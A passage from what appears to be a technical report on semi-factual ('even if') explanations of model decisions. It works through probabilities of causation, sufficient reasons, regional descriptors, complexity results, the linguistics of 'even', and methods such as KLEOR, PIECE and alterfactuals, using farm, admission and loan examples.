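Imagine that researchers fertilise 100 fields and get 80 good harvests. On 100 similar fields without fertiliser they get 50. If they chose the fields at random, about 50 of the fertilised hundred would have had a good harvest without any help. Suppose also that fertiliser never spoils a harvest. Then those 50 fields are all among the 80, and

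1 − PN = 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%.

The other 30 good harvests needed the fertiliser, so PN is 37.5%.

If fertiliser can spoil a harvest, the same results fit other mixtures of fields. These are the two extremes:

| Type of field | Fertiliser never does harm | Fertiliser does as much harm as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Good harvest either way | 50 | 30 |
| Good harvest only with fertiliser | 30 | 50 |
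| Good harvest only without fertiliser | 0 | 20 |
| Poor harvest either way | 20 | 0 |

Both columns give 80 good harvests with fertiliser and 50 without. In the right-hand column, only 30 of the 80 would have been good anyway, so 1 − PN is 37.5%. The experiment alone shows only that 1 − PN is between 37.5% and 62.5%, and a larger experiment would not narrow this range, because we can never observe a field's type.

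Even at 62.5%, the "even if" sentence would be true of most farmers who heard it, but fertiliser would still have raised the share of good harvests from 50% to 80%. A semi-factual can therefore hold for most people with the outcome when the factor has a large effect on the population.

Random choice matters as much as the assumption about harm. When people decide for themselves whether to take a treatment, an experiment on its own puts no limits on PN for those who chose it, and nor do records of what happened to them. Tian and Pearl show that the two together can be very informative. In their made-up example, a man called Mr A chose to take a drug and died, and a court wants to know whether he would have died anyway. These are the deaths per thousand patients:

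| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The probability that Mr A would have died without the drug, 1 − PN, is zero, though one might infer 87.5% from the experiment alone by reasoning that 14 of every 16 deaths would have happened anyway. Of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 1,000 took the drug and 1,000 avoided it. According to the experiment, 28 of those 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for that whole number, so every user who died, including Mr A, would have lived without it. This holds whether or not the drug can prevent deaths.

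All of this assumes that each field or patient has a settled response to each treatment. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drop that assumption and let chance affect the outcome even when the model includes every cause. If there are no hidden causes, a good harvest with fertiliser gives no information about what luck the field would have had without it. The probability of a good harvest anyway is then the rate on unfertilised fields, 50%, which corresponds to 40 of the 80. If there may be hidden causes of any kind, Watson and Beckers get the same bounds as Tian and Pearl. They can narrow these bounds by assuming, for example, that no hidden condition makes an outcome certain.

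### Zero weights

It is much easier to prove that an input is causally inert in a model than in a farm field, because people can read the model's formula. When a causal model of a farm has no nitrogen in its equation for yield, somebody has assumed that nitrogen has no direct effect on yield. Pearl (2001), in *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*, stresses that such assumptions generally can't be tested without experiments. But when nitrogen is missing from a trained model's formula, its absence is a fact about the program.

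Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Even-if Explanations: Formal Foundations, Priorities and Complexity*, give a tiny hiring model as an example. Each feature is 1 if true and 0 if false:

score = 1 − 2 × (part-time) + 2 × (asks for under $5,000 a month) + 0 × (on site).

The company hires anyone whose score is at least 0. It rejects only applicants who want part-time work at $5,000 a month or more. Working on site has zero weight, which proves that it is inert for every applicant, for both the score and the decision.

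A nonzero weight does not prove that a feature affects decisions. If working on site added 0.5, it would change every score. But the rejected applicants start at −1, so half a point would not get any of them to 0, and the company would make the same decisions.

Alfano and colleagues define a semi-factual as an input that differs from the actual one in as many features as possible and still gets the same decision. Suppose a person asks for full-time work on site at under $5,000. Two inputs qualify, and they give the explanations "you would have been hired even if you had asked for remote work and a higher salary" and "you would have been hired even if you had asked for remote work and a part-time contract". Each explanation combines remote work, which doesn't matter for any applicant, with a feature that matters for some, and doesn't show which is which. The person also can't make all three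 changes at once, because asking for both a higher salary and a part-time contract would lead to rejection.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use this idea to give "even if ... because ..." an exact meaning. In their example, a college admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and have at least one of high grades, work experience or a previous application. Another version of the rule adds a rich home town to those three options.

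Jackie failed the exam and had low grades, and the college turned her down. The sentence "Even if you had had high grades, you would have been refused, because you failed the exam" is true under Darwiche and Hirth's definition. The definition requires that the decision stay the same when her grades are changed to high, and that the reason given after "because" be the only sufficient reason for the new decision.

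Susan was a first-time applicant with no work experience who passed the exam, had high grades and came from a rich town. Under the version of the rule that counts home towns, the college would have admitted her even if her grades had been low, because she passed the exam and came from a rich town. This explanation has the same form as Jackie's but supports a weaker conclusion. Jackie's failed exam guarantees refusal whatever else changes, whereas Susan's grades can change without affecting her admission only if her home town stays the same. With neither high grades nor a rich home town, she would be refused.

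The sufficient reasons for the original decisions show the difference. None of Jackie's includes grades. Susan has two, one combining the exam with her grades and the other combining the exam with her home town.

Darwiche and Hirth use this to show that the reasons behind one decision can prove that a feature affects another, even if it made no difference to the first. A third college requires good grades plus any one of three things: a pass in the exam, being male, or a rich home town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her home town made no difference, because her grades and exam result were enough. But her grades and home town together form a second sufficient reason, which alone proves that the college treats some other pair of applicants differently because of where they come from. For example, Nancy and Heather are both women with good grades who failed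 the exam, but only Heather gets in, because her home town is rich.

So a full list of the reasons for one decision can show that a feature had no effect on that decision. A semi-factual about Lisa's home town would be true, but would probably suggest that it did have an effect. Proving that home town is inert in every case would require showing that it appears in no sufficient reason for any decision.

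*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) extends sufficient reasons from single values to sets of values. In one example, Lara has diabetes and blood type A, and her weight is irrelevant to the decision about her. An ordinary sufficient reason for the decision is that she has diabetes and blood type A. A more general one is that she has diabetes and her blood type is neither AB nor O. From the general reason, Lara can also learn that her weight would still be irrelevant if her blood type were B.

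### A small tree

A decision tree asks one question at a time and follows a branch for each answer. Here is one for predicting yields:

- If the soil's pH is under 5.5, predict a low yield.
- Otherwise, predict a high yield if the farmer applies at least 100 kilograms of nitrogen, and a low yield if not.

A field with a pH of 5 goes straight to "low" before any question about nitrogen comes up. The prediction is low at any amount of nitrogen, because of the pH. The path through the tree is the whole proof, and no one needs to try a single amount. These are the sufficient reasons for four fields:

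| pH | Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Prediction | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | Low | The pH |
| 5 | 60 | Low | The pH; separately, the nitrogen |
| 6 | 60 | Low | The nitrogen |
| 6 | 120 | High | The pH and the nitrogen together |

On the field with a pH of 5 and 60 kilograms of nitrogen, doubling the nitrogen would not change the prediction, and neither would raising the pH to 6. Doing both would change it from low to high. A farmer given two true semi-factuals, one for each feature, might easily conclude that neither feature is worth changing.

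Nitrogen is inert at every value on both acid fields. On the field with 60 kilograms, it also appears in a sufficient reason, so that field alone proves that nitrogen affects the prediction elsewhere, as with Lisa's home town. On the field with 120 kilograms, nitrogen appears in no sufficient reason, so that field alone doesn't prove this.

For a linear model, finding the smallest sufficient reason takes little more than sorting the features by how much each adds to the score. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) describes the method, which John's loan can illustrate. It starts from the worst possible applicant, who has a rating of 300, requests $100,000, and scores −50. Approval requires a score of 310. John's rating would add 400 points, and his amount would add 290.5. Adding the larger gain first brings the score to 350, so his rating is sufficient by itself. For Mark, the amount adds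 280 points and the rating adds 250. Neither is enough alone, so his approval needs both.

This always gives the smallest number of features, because if the largest gains on the list are not enough, no other set of the same size can be enough.

### Boxes

Most applicants would want to know how much they can change each feature without changing the decision, which a list of fixed values doesn't show. In *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) look for the largest "box" around a case inside which the prediction stays almost the same. A box is a range for each numerical feature and a set of options for each of the others, and every point in it is a semi-factual.

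Their example is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and asks for €4,000 over 30 months to buy a car. A model puts her in the moderate risk class, and the bank rejects her. The table compares how far each feature can move by itself with how far the features can move together:

| Feature | Actual value | By itself | Together with the others | Range in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19–75 | 19–22 | 19–75 |
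| Amount (€) | 4,000 | 2,127–8,424 | 4,000–5,389 | 276–18,424 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 6–44 | 26–33 | 6–72 |
| Housing | Rents | Any | Rents | Any |
| Savings | Little | Any | Any | Any |

"Even if you were 75, your loan would still be a moderate risk" is true for this woman, and it stays true with any other age in the data. Age is therefore inert in her case by the usual test of changing one input at a time. But when the other features can also vary within the box, the prediction is no longer guaranteed if she is even a year older. Savings do seem not to matter to this prediction, since they can take any value in both columns.

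Dandl and colleagues prove two results about when a box can be read this way. First, if any enlargement of the box would include a point with a different prediction, the box covers the full range of every feature the model doesn't use. The short range for age is therefore a sign that the model uses age. Second, if every point in the box has the right prediction, the box can't cover the full range of a feature that is relevant to that prediction.

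A computer usually can't check every point, so the method estimates the share of correct predictions from the training data or from random points in the box. If 1,000 random points included no exceptions, one could be about 95% confident that exceptions fill less than 0.3% of the box. That is good evidence but not proof, and an applicant could still be one of the exceptions. Anchors, an older method that fixes some features and lets the rest vary freely, is even less strict. By default, it accepts a rule that gives the right prediction 95% of the time.

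### How hard the proofs are to compute

Whether a computer can find such guarantees in reasonable time depends on the type of model. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for finding the smallest sufficient reason and for finding the largest harmless change, which is the definition Alfano and colleagues use.

| Model | Smallest sufficient reason | Largest harmless change |
|---|---|---|
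| Linear model with a threshold | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier | Polynomial time | No result |
| Decision list | NP-hard | No result |
| Nearest neighbours | NP-hard | No result |
| Neural network (ReLU) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear models, diagrams or networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | No result |

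A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, and no path tests the same feature twice. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the answers of the most similar past cases. ReLU networks are a common kind of neural network.

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is usually manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe there is none. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

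The neural network's row shows, in computational terms, the difference between a single semi-factual and a proof of inertness. A claim that a large change leaves the decision the same can be checked by running the network once on the changed input, though finding that input is hard. A claim that three features guarantee a decision is hard even to check, because it covers every setting of all the other features.

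For linear models, Alfano and colleagues show that a simple strategy finds the largest number of changes that can be made without altering the decision. It starts with the changes that lower the score least and stops when the next one would alter the decision. In the hiring example, the full-time applicant starts with a score of 3. Switching to remote work doesn't lower the score, and either of the other two changes lowers it by 2 points, to 1. Making the third change as well would alter the decision, so the maximum is two changes.

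For monotonic classifiers, Marques-Silva and colleagues find a set of features from which none can be removed, but a different set might be smaller. The table's entry for decision trees probably describes the same kind of set. Most of the results assume yes-or-no features, and all of them describe the worst case, so a particular neural network may be much easier to analyze than the table suggests.

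Requiring realistic inputs can also make an easy problem hard. If an explanation may use only inputs that a neural network classifies as plausible, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a linear model. Artelt and colleagues also prove that for several kinds of model, no fast method can reliably get close to the best counterfactual unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. Nobody has yet done the equivalent work for semi-factuals.

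## What the words "even if" add

In experiments, semi-factuals do make people judge the key feature to be less of a cause, as Aryal and Keane report in their 2023 survey. A farmer who hears that "even if you doubled your fertiliser use, your yield would not increase" might reach that judgement in five steps:

1. With twice the fertiliser, the yield would be the same.
2. "Even" marks doubling as the change most likely to alter the yield.
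3. So smaller changes would not alter it either.
4. So fertiliser does not matter on this field.
5. So fertiliser does not matter.

On the acid field the conclusion is false although the sentence is true, so at least one step must be wrong.

### What the sentence says about the outcome

The farmer's statement that the yield "would not increase" is true if the yield would stay the same or if it would fall, which can happen when a crop gets far too much nitrogen.

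The words "even if" also don't guarantee an unchanged outcome. Bennett's *Even if* discusses a boss who would fire an employee for drinking any alcohol. "Even if he were to drink just a little, she would fire him" is true of this boss, but the employee may never drink and may keep the job for life. Here "even" applies to "just a little", and the sentence means that a small amount would be enough to get him fired. In this report's terms, the sentence is a counterfactual, because drinking would change the outcome.

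A semi-factual can also lack the word "even", as in "I wouldn't marry you if you were the last man on earth", an example from *Concessive Conditionals Without Even if and Nonconcessive Conditionals with Even if* (Gomes, 2019). Kedziorski (2013) defines semi-factuals more by the fact that the outcome actually holds than by the word "even".

### How "even" ranks the alternatives

One of Aryal and Keane's examples is the claim that the United States would have lost the Vietnam War even if it had used nuclear weapons. The hearer imagines a scale of military force with nuclear weapons near the top, and infers that more troops or bombers would not have won the war either. Philosophers and linguists mostly agree that "even" picks out something more surprising or extreme than the alternatives. They disagree about how extreme it has to be and what it implies about the alternatives.

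On Bennett's 1982 account, "Even Neville passed the exam" is appropriate if the speaker and hearer both have in mind another fact, such as Maynard's pass, that is less surprising than Neville's pass and forms part of a more general truth with it. Stephen Barker argued in 1991 that Neville's pass must instead be an extreme instance of a universal claim, for example that everyone in the class passed.

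In *Linguistic Meaning, Truth Conditions and Relevance*, Iten (2005) tests such accounts on an imaginary class of seven students. They are, from best to worst, April, Maynard, June, Julie, Augusta, Sebastian and Neville.

| Who passed | Sentence | How it sounds | Bennett's 1982 prediction | Barker's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | "Even Sebastian failed" | Odd | Fine | Odd |
| April, Maynard and Neville | "Even Neville passed" | Odd | Fine | Odd |
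| Everyone except Neville | "Even Sebastian passed" | Fine | Fine | Odd |

Bennett's early account is too permissive because it requires only one less surprising fact, which is easy to find. When nobody passes, for example, Neville's failure meets the requirement because it is less surprising than Sebastian's. Barker's account is too strict because it requires a universal claim, which a single exception makes false.

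One repair, from Francescotti's *Even* (1995), requires the fact to be more surprising than most of the alternatives. This handles the class in which everyone failed, but not the one in which only three passed, since Neville's pass is more surprising than both of the others. Bennett later accepted a case of that kind as a counterexample and added a scale to his account, so that "Even Neville passed" requires that the passes already under discussion extend some way down the range of ability and that Neville's lies further down.

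Iten proposes that speakers use "even" to prompt the hearer to find, from background knowledge, a scale on which the stated fact is at the extreme end and makes the other facts more likely. A speaker can withdraw the suggestion about the other facts without contradiction, for example by saying that even Neville passed and then adding that April didn't.

In the farmer example, these accounts differ in what they imply about smaller increases. On Barker's account, the speaker implies that no increase within some understood range would help. On Iten's, if doubling the fertiliser would fail, smaller increases are more likely to fail too. Bennett's later account requires only that some milder claim be in the background, perhaps that 10% more fertiliser would not help.

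None of the three makes the implication part of what the sentence strictly asserts. Francescotti supports this view with the example of a bet. Suppose you bet that "even Albert failed the exam", and Albert did fail, but everyone had expected it. "Even" was a poor word choice, but it would be strange to say that you had lost the bet. William Lycan disagreed, and on his first account the sentence is false unless every relevant person failed.

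Whichever account is right, "most likely to alter the yield" is too strong. Bennett points out that "even Smith won a prize" can be appropriate when a weaker student, Jones, also won one. Similarly, Mark's bank could tell him that he would have been approved even if he had asked for $65,000, although it would have refused $70,000.

The scale also covers only increases in fertiliser. The farmer expects more fertiliser to raise the yield, so doubling is an extreme case. Halving is not on the scale, because nobody expects the yield to rise with less fertiliser. Even on Barker's account, then, the sentence implies nothing about halving.

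### A yield with a hump

The linguist Fauconnier proposed a scalar account in 1975. He held that what is true at the extreme end of the scale is presumably true of everything before it. Bennett saw no reason to accept this. He imagined erratic examiners who give prizes to some weak students but pass over many middling ones. If Smith is one of the weak students who won, "Even Smith won a prize" is a reasonable comment, although many better students won nothing.

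A crop can respond to nitrogen in a similar way. Suppose that on a third field, for amounts between 60 and 300 kilograms per hectare, the yield follows

Y = 6 − ((N − 180)/60)².

| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | 60 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (tonnes per hectare) | 2 | 5 | 5.75 | 6 | 5.75 | 5 | 2 |

The farmer applies 120 kilograms and harvests 5 tonnes. With 240 kilograms the harvest would also be 5 tonnes, so the sentence about doubling is true. But 180 kilograms would give 6 tonnes, so the inference from doubling to smaller increases fails here. That inference is safe only if the yield never changes direction between 120 and 240 kilograms.

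An agronomist who knew this curve would probably not choose the farmer's sentence, because 180 kilograms is the obvious amount to mention. But a computer program might, because the 2026 definition by Aryal and Keane places no condition on the cases between the actual one and the imagined one. Suppose a model predicts a "high" yield above 5.5 tonnes and a "low" one otherwise. A program that looks for the largest change with the same prediction could go straight from 120 to 300 kilograms and report that the yield would be low even then. It would not mention that the model predicts a high yield from about 138 to 222 kilograms.

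### "Still" and "consequently"

Gundersen and Kallestrup (2023) begin *Counterfactuals, irrelevant semifactuals and the $1.000.000 bet* by asking whether you would have read the first sentence of a paper if a butterfly in Brazil had drunk some extra nectar for breakfast. They answer both yes and no. You would *still* have read it, because the nectar would not have stopped you. But it is false that you would *consequently* have read it, because the nectar would not have caused you to read. Someone who says "consequently" asserts that the nectar is causally relevant, and someone who says "still" denies it. Gundersen and Kallestrup call the "still" sentence an irrelevant semifactual.

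Without this distinction, a plausible principle leads to an absurd result. The principle is that if something happened, and a change is irrelevant to it, then it would also have happened with the change. Gundersen and Kallestrup count a change A as relevant to an outcome C if C would happen given A and would not happen without A. Now take any outcome C that occurred and any change A at all:

- Suppose that "if A, then C" is false.
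- Then A is not relevant to C, because relevance requires "if A, then C" to be true.
- By the principle, "if A, then C" is true, which contradicts the supposition.

So "if A, then C" is true for every A. For example, you would have read the sentence even if someone had offered you $1,000,000 not to.

Gundersen and Kallestrup reply that the argument changes the meaning of "if A, then C" halfway through. In the definition of relevance it means "if A, then consequently C", and in the principle it means "if A, then still C", so the contradiction disappears. This distinction alone doesn't seem to be enough. Nobody reads a sentence as a consequence of being offered money not to, so the offer counts as irrelevant, and the principle implies that you would have turned down the money. The definition also has to count a change as relevant if it would prevent the outcome. Gundersen and Kallestrup discuss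 such a definition too, and it correctly counts the money as relevant and the nectar as irrelevant, since only the money would have stopped you.

The farmer's sentence is of the "still" kind, meaning that the yield would still have been 5 tonnes with double the fertiliser. In that sense, doubling is irrelevant to this harvest. But halving is relevant on the acid field, so the fourth step, that fertiliser does not matter on this field, does not follow.

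To judge whether a "still" sentence is true, we also have to decide which facts to hold fixed. Philosophers often discuss this with an example from Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone tosses a coin and, while it is in the air, offers you a bet on heads. You decline, and it lands heads. Most people agree that if you had bet, the coin would still have landed heads. Walters argues in *Possible World Semantics and True-True Counterfactuals* that this is because we hold fixed the effects of any causal chain that does not depend on the imagined change, and how the coin lands does not depend on your bet.

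We can't hold fixed the facts that depend on the change. *Morgenbesser's Coin and Counterfactuals with True Components* (2009) contrasts the coin with a man called Fred, who always takes his hat when it rains and takes it half the time when it is dry. It is raining and Fred has his hat. We can't say that he would have taken it if the day had been dry, because the rain influenced whether he took it. In the farmer's case, we can hold the weather fixed but not the weeds, if the extra nitrogen would feed them too. Someone therefore needs to know a good deal about what causes what before they can say that the yield would be the same, though saying so can pass that knowledge on to the farmer.

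Some philosophers think such sentences are true only if their two parts are connected. They often hold this view because of a problem with sentences whose parts are both true. In an example from Michael McDermott, a gambler bets that a coin will land heads twice, and it does. "If at least one head had come up, the gambler would have won" is true on the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, which looks at the possible situations most similar to the actual one, because no situation is more similar to the actual one than itself. McDermott finds the sentence false, because one head is not enough to win. His verdict is easy to explain if a true counterfactual (in the philosophers' broad sense) needs a connection between its parts.

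Walters objects that requiring a connection rules out too much. "If you had scratched your nose, the coin would still have landed heads" seems true because noses and coins are not connected. The same objection applies to the neighbour's field, where yield does not depend on nitrogen at all. If a connection were necessary, the farmer's sentence would be false there, even though that is the only field where the farmer's reasoning reaches a true conclusion. However, Walters notes that Ian Phillips rejects irrelevant semifactuals when the outcome is a matter of chance, which could matter for harvests.

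### "Regardless" and "in spite of"

Gomes compares "even if" with "whether or not". "Whether or not she goes, he'll go" means that he will go regardless, and leaves open whether her going makes him more or less likely to go. "Even if she goes, he'll go" adds that her going makes him less likely to go.

The farmer's sentence likewise implies that one would expect doubling the fertiliser to raise the yield. "Even if you painted your tractor blue, your yield would not increase" is just as true, but it sounds like a joke because nobody expects paint to help. The "even if" sentence about fertiliser sounds natural partly because people believe that fertiliser usually works.

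That belief may be correct, with this field as an exception, or it may be a mistake that the speaker wants to correct. "Even" fits both cases, so it doesn't support the final step of generalising from this field to all uses of fertiliser. If anything, it suggests that this field is an exception. Similarly, few people who hear that nuclear weapons would not have won the Vietnam War conclude that nuclear weapons make no difference to wars.

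### The dispute over "other things being equal"

In 2023 Aryal and Keane required that other things be equal, but in 2026 they wrote that semi-factuals do not seem to assume this. Part of the difficulty is that "other things being equal" can mean two things. It can mean that the comparison keeps everything else as it was, so that the farmer imagines the same field in the same season with more fertiliser. It can also mean that the result doesn't depend on what those other things are. The 2023 requirements include both.

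The farmer needs the comparison to keep everything else the same. Otherwise the imagined year with twice the fertiliser might also be drier, and the drought could hide a real gain.

The stronger requirement, that the result not depend on other conditions, would make the sentence much more informative. If the farmer could trust the speaker to have checked this, an unchanged yield here would also be good evidence about other fields and seasons, and the last step would be fairly safe for increases in fertiliser. But the speaker could no longer use the sentence about the acid field.

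On the 2026 view, the sentence is acceptable for the acid field and should make the farmer wonder what is limiting the yield. Aryal and Keane offer some evidence that another factor is usually involved. They examined about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals that eight methods had produced on seven datasets, and measured how much each feature contributed to the prediction as the key feature moved from its actual value to the imagined one. In 89% of cases, the key feature's contribution weakened while another feature's grew. As Mark's loan rises from $20,000 to $65,000, for example, his credit rating contributes more to his approval, although the rating stays at 550. When a feature contributes more without changing, it is normally interacting with the one that does change. The strict 2023 requirement might therefore exclude most good semi-factuals.

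A farmer who looks for the other factor may test the soil, find that it is too acidic and spread lime. Extra nitrogen then raises the yield, so the sentence has led the farmer to nearly the opposite of "fertiliser does not matter". On the field where yield rises and then falls as nitrogen increases, the search would find nothing, because excess nitrogen alone brings the yield back down to 5 tonnes at 240 kilograms.

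## Features that do nothing and features that stop short of a threshold

When an "even if" sentence about a model's decision is true, the model may ignore the key feature, or changing that feature may move the score without taking it across the threshold.

### The same decision with a lower score

The formula invented earlier for Mark's bank is one of many that fit the three applicants. Here is another, again with R for the credit rating and A for the loan in thousands of dollars:

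score = R/100 − A/20, and the bank approves if the score is more than 2.

Under either formula, the bank lends to John and Mark and refuses Mary her $70,000. The formulas disagree about other requests. Mary could get $10,000 under the new one, for example, but not under the old one. Mark's rating is 550, which gives these results:

| Mark's loan | Score | Decision | The bank would refuse this loan at a rating of |
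|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 4.5 | Approved | 300 or less |
| $65,000 | 2.25 | Approved | 525 or less |
| $70,000 | 2.0 | Refused | 550 or less |

"Even if you had asked for $65,000, the bank would have approved the loan" is true, although each extra $1,000 lowers any applicant's score by 0.05. Asking for $65,000 instead of $20,000 would move Mark's score nine-tenths of the way down to the threshold. If his rating had dropped by 25 points before he applied, the bank would still have approved $20,000 but not $65,000.

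Suppose the application form also asks which branch he visited, and the formula ignores the answer. "Even if you had gone to another branch, the bank would have approved the loan" is also true and has the same form as the sentence about the amount. But unlike a different amount, a different branch would leave his score at 4.5.

### How programs choose a semi-factual

Most programs that generate semi-factuals look for a large change, a case near the decision boundary, or both. Suppose the bank keeps records of three past applicants:

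| Past applicant | Rating | Loan | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 560 | $70,000 | 2.1 | Approved |
| Ben | 850 | $100,000 | 3.5 | Approved |
| Carl | 530 | $70,000 | 1.8 | Refused |

KLEOR, a method that Lisa Cummins and Derek Bridge published in 2006, uses a counterfactual as a guide. For Mark, it first finds the most similar applicant who got the opposite decision, Carl. Its simplest version then returns the approved applicant most similar to Carl, who is Anna. Aryal and Keane describe two stricter versions in their 2023 survey. One also requires the chosen applicant to be closer to Mark than Carl is. The other makes this comparison feature by feature and favours applicants who are closer on as many features as possible.

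The survey also introduces a deliberately simple method, the most distant neighbour, which doesn't use a counterfactual. It takes one feature at a time as the key feature and gives each past applicant with the same decision a value:

value = (number of features that match ÷ number of features) + (difference on the key feature ÷ largest such difference).

Two numbers match if they differ by no more than a fifth of the feature's standard deviation. Suppose ratings of 550 and 560 match. With the loan amount as the key feature, Anna's value is 1/2 + 50/80 = 1.125 and Ben's is 0/2 + 80/80 = 1, so the method picks Anna. It repeats this for every feature, treating higher and lower numbers separately, and reports the applicant with the highest value overall.

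On three of the seven datasets in the survey, all of this method's choices differed from the original case in more than three features. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, therefore divide the value by the number of features that don't match. Anna's value stays at 1.125, and Ben's drops to 0.5.

Using past cases such as Anna's also carries a risk. A program that picks her case might wrongly tell Mark that the bank would have approved him even for $70,000. His score would have been exactly 2, so the bank would have refused. Anna got her loan because her rating was ten points higher than his, but the method treated the two ratings as the same. Running the model on Mark's own details with the new amount would catch the mistake.

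PIECE, the program by Kenny and Keane that made a handwritten 9 look like a 4, builds a new case instead of looking one up. It works in four steps:

1. It chooses a class that the image could switch to, such as "4".
2. Among the features that the classifier has learned, it finds those with values that would be unusual in that class, with a probability below 5%.
3. It replaces these values with typical ones, starting with the most unusual, but only where this pushes the classifier towards the other class.
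4. It stops just before the decision changes, and a second network draws the result.

The same steps work for Mark. Suppose that refused applicants typically have a rating of 400 and ask for $60,000, and that Mark's $20,000 request is more unusual for that group than his rating. Changing the loan to $60,000 gives a score of 2.5, still an approval. Changing the rating to 400 as well would give 1, a refusal, so the program stops after the first change and reports that he could have asked for $60,000 and still been approved.

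A feature that does nothing can't change the classifier's output, so it never gets past the third step in the image version of PIECE. Someone who knows how PIECE works should therefore take its choice of a feature as a sign that the feature matters. KLEOR also tends to select features that matter, because it searches for cases close to a counterfactual. The most distant neighbour method favours neither kind of feature, since one that the model ignores and one that it relies on can both reach the largest difference in the formula.

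The usual ways of grading semi-factuals don't separate the two kinds of feature either. In 2024 Aryal and Keane compared eight methods, half of them guided by counterfactuals, on seven datasets. They graded each semi-factual on its distance from the original case, its plausibility, how few features it changed, how stable it was under small changes to the original case, and how easily one could confuse it with a case from the other class. No method did best on most of these measures, and guidance from counterfactuals didn't determine the ranking. A semi-factual about the branch Mark visited could score well on all five measures.

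The criteria for grading semi-factuals also conflict. The 2023 survey counts closeness to a counterfactual as a strength, while the 2024 comparison penalises semi-factuals that are easy to confuse with the other class. Artelt and colleagues say some methods require the distance to the boundary to shrink or stay the same, so a feature can qualify whether or not it moves the score.

### Explanations that keep the score still

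*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposed a type of explanation specifically for irrelevant features. Its example is a lender whose model is supposed to be fair. "If your income were higher, you would be creditworthy" doesn't rule out that skin colour also affects the decision. "No matter what your skin colour is, the decision would not change" addresses that worry directly.

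Write x for the original input, M for the model's decision, B for the decision boundary and d for distance. An alterfactual is the input a that makes d(x, a) as large as possible while

M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B).

A typical semi-factual moves the input towards the decision boundary without crossing it, while an alterfactual moves it parallel to the boundary. Under the bank's formula, the distance to the boundary depends only on the score, so an alterfactual must leave the score unchanged. Going to another branch therefore counts as an alterfactual change, but asking for $65,000 doesn't because it changes the score.

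But the definition has a loophole. If Mark's rating were 850 and he asked for $80,000, his score would be 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, the same as before. If ratings stop at 850, this is the largest change he could make to the two numbers without moving towards or away from the boundary. Both features affect the score, but the changes cancel out. Mertes and colleagues intend only irrelevant features to change, but the formal conditions don't guarantee this.

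Changing one feature at a time solves the problem for this formula, but not for every model. On the field where too much nitrogen reduced the harvest, 120 and 240 kilograms both gave 5 tonnes, so comparing only those two amounts would make nitrogen appear to have no effect on yield. Testing one altered amount isn't enough to support a "no matter what" claim, which covers every value of the feature.

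The 2022 paper used an imaginary classifier. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, built a program that makes alterfactuals for real image classifiers. One network, the generator, alters images, and another tries to tell the altered images from real ones. During training, the generator pays a penalty when

- the second network spots the altered image as a fake or as a poor match for its class,
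- the classifier's output for the altered image differs from its output for the original,
- the two images look alike, or
- the distance to the decision boundary changes.

Nobody can read the boundary of a neural network directly, so the last penalty uses a stand-in. The researchers train a support vector machine on the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. This separates the two classes with a flat boundary, and the distance to a flat boundary is easy to calculate.

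They tried the program on pictures of ankle boots and sneakers. It changed the colour of the shoes and the width of the boots' shafts, while counterfactuals from a similar program added or removed the shaft. They then left out the boundary penalty for three other sets of images. In this table, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means identical images:

| Images | Boundary penalty | Same decision | Average similarity |
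|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots and sneakers | Yes | 96.2% | 0.32 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | No | 95.9% | 0.425 |
| Face masks worn correctly or incorrectly | No | 84.3% | 0.091 |
| The same faces in greyscale | No | 48.9% | 0.002 |

In the greyscale examples, only the mask stays the same, and Mertes and colleagues infer from this that everything else is irrelevant. That is hard to accept, because the decision changed for more than half of the altered images. The missing penalty may not be why so many decisions changed, since they also trained the greyscale program for fewer rounds. They acknowledge that even an unchanged distance doesn't guarantee that only irrelevant features have changed, though they found it a good indicator.

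*NoMatterXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for text. It removes each word in turn to measure how much the probability of the predicted class drops. Starting with the words that matter least, it swaps each for an opposite, such as "Republicans" for "Democrats". Each swap must keep the predicted class, change its probability by no more than 5 percentage points and leave the sentence similar overall. The paper reports success rates of up to 95%.

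Comparing probabilities as well as decisions can still miss a large change in the model's raw score. Many classifiers turn a raw score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which flattens out near 0 and 1. A raw score of 8 gives 99.97% and a raw score of 4 gives 98.2%, so a swap that halved the score from 8 to 4 would change the probability by less than 2 percentage points and pass this check.

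### Looking for the hidden feature

When the key feature does matter, something else must be keeping the decision from changing. Aryal and Keane (2026) call this the hidden feature and try to find it automatically. In Mark's case, it is his credit rating.

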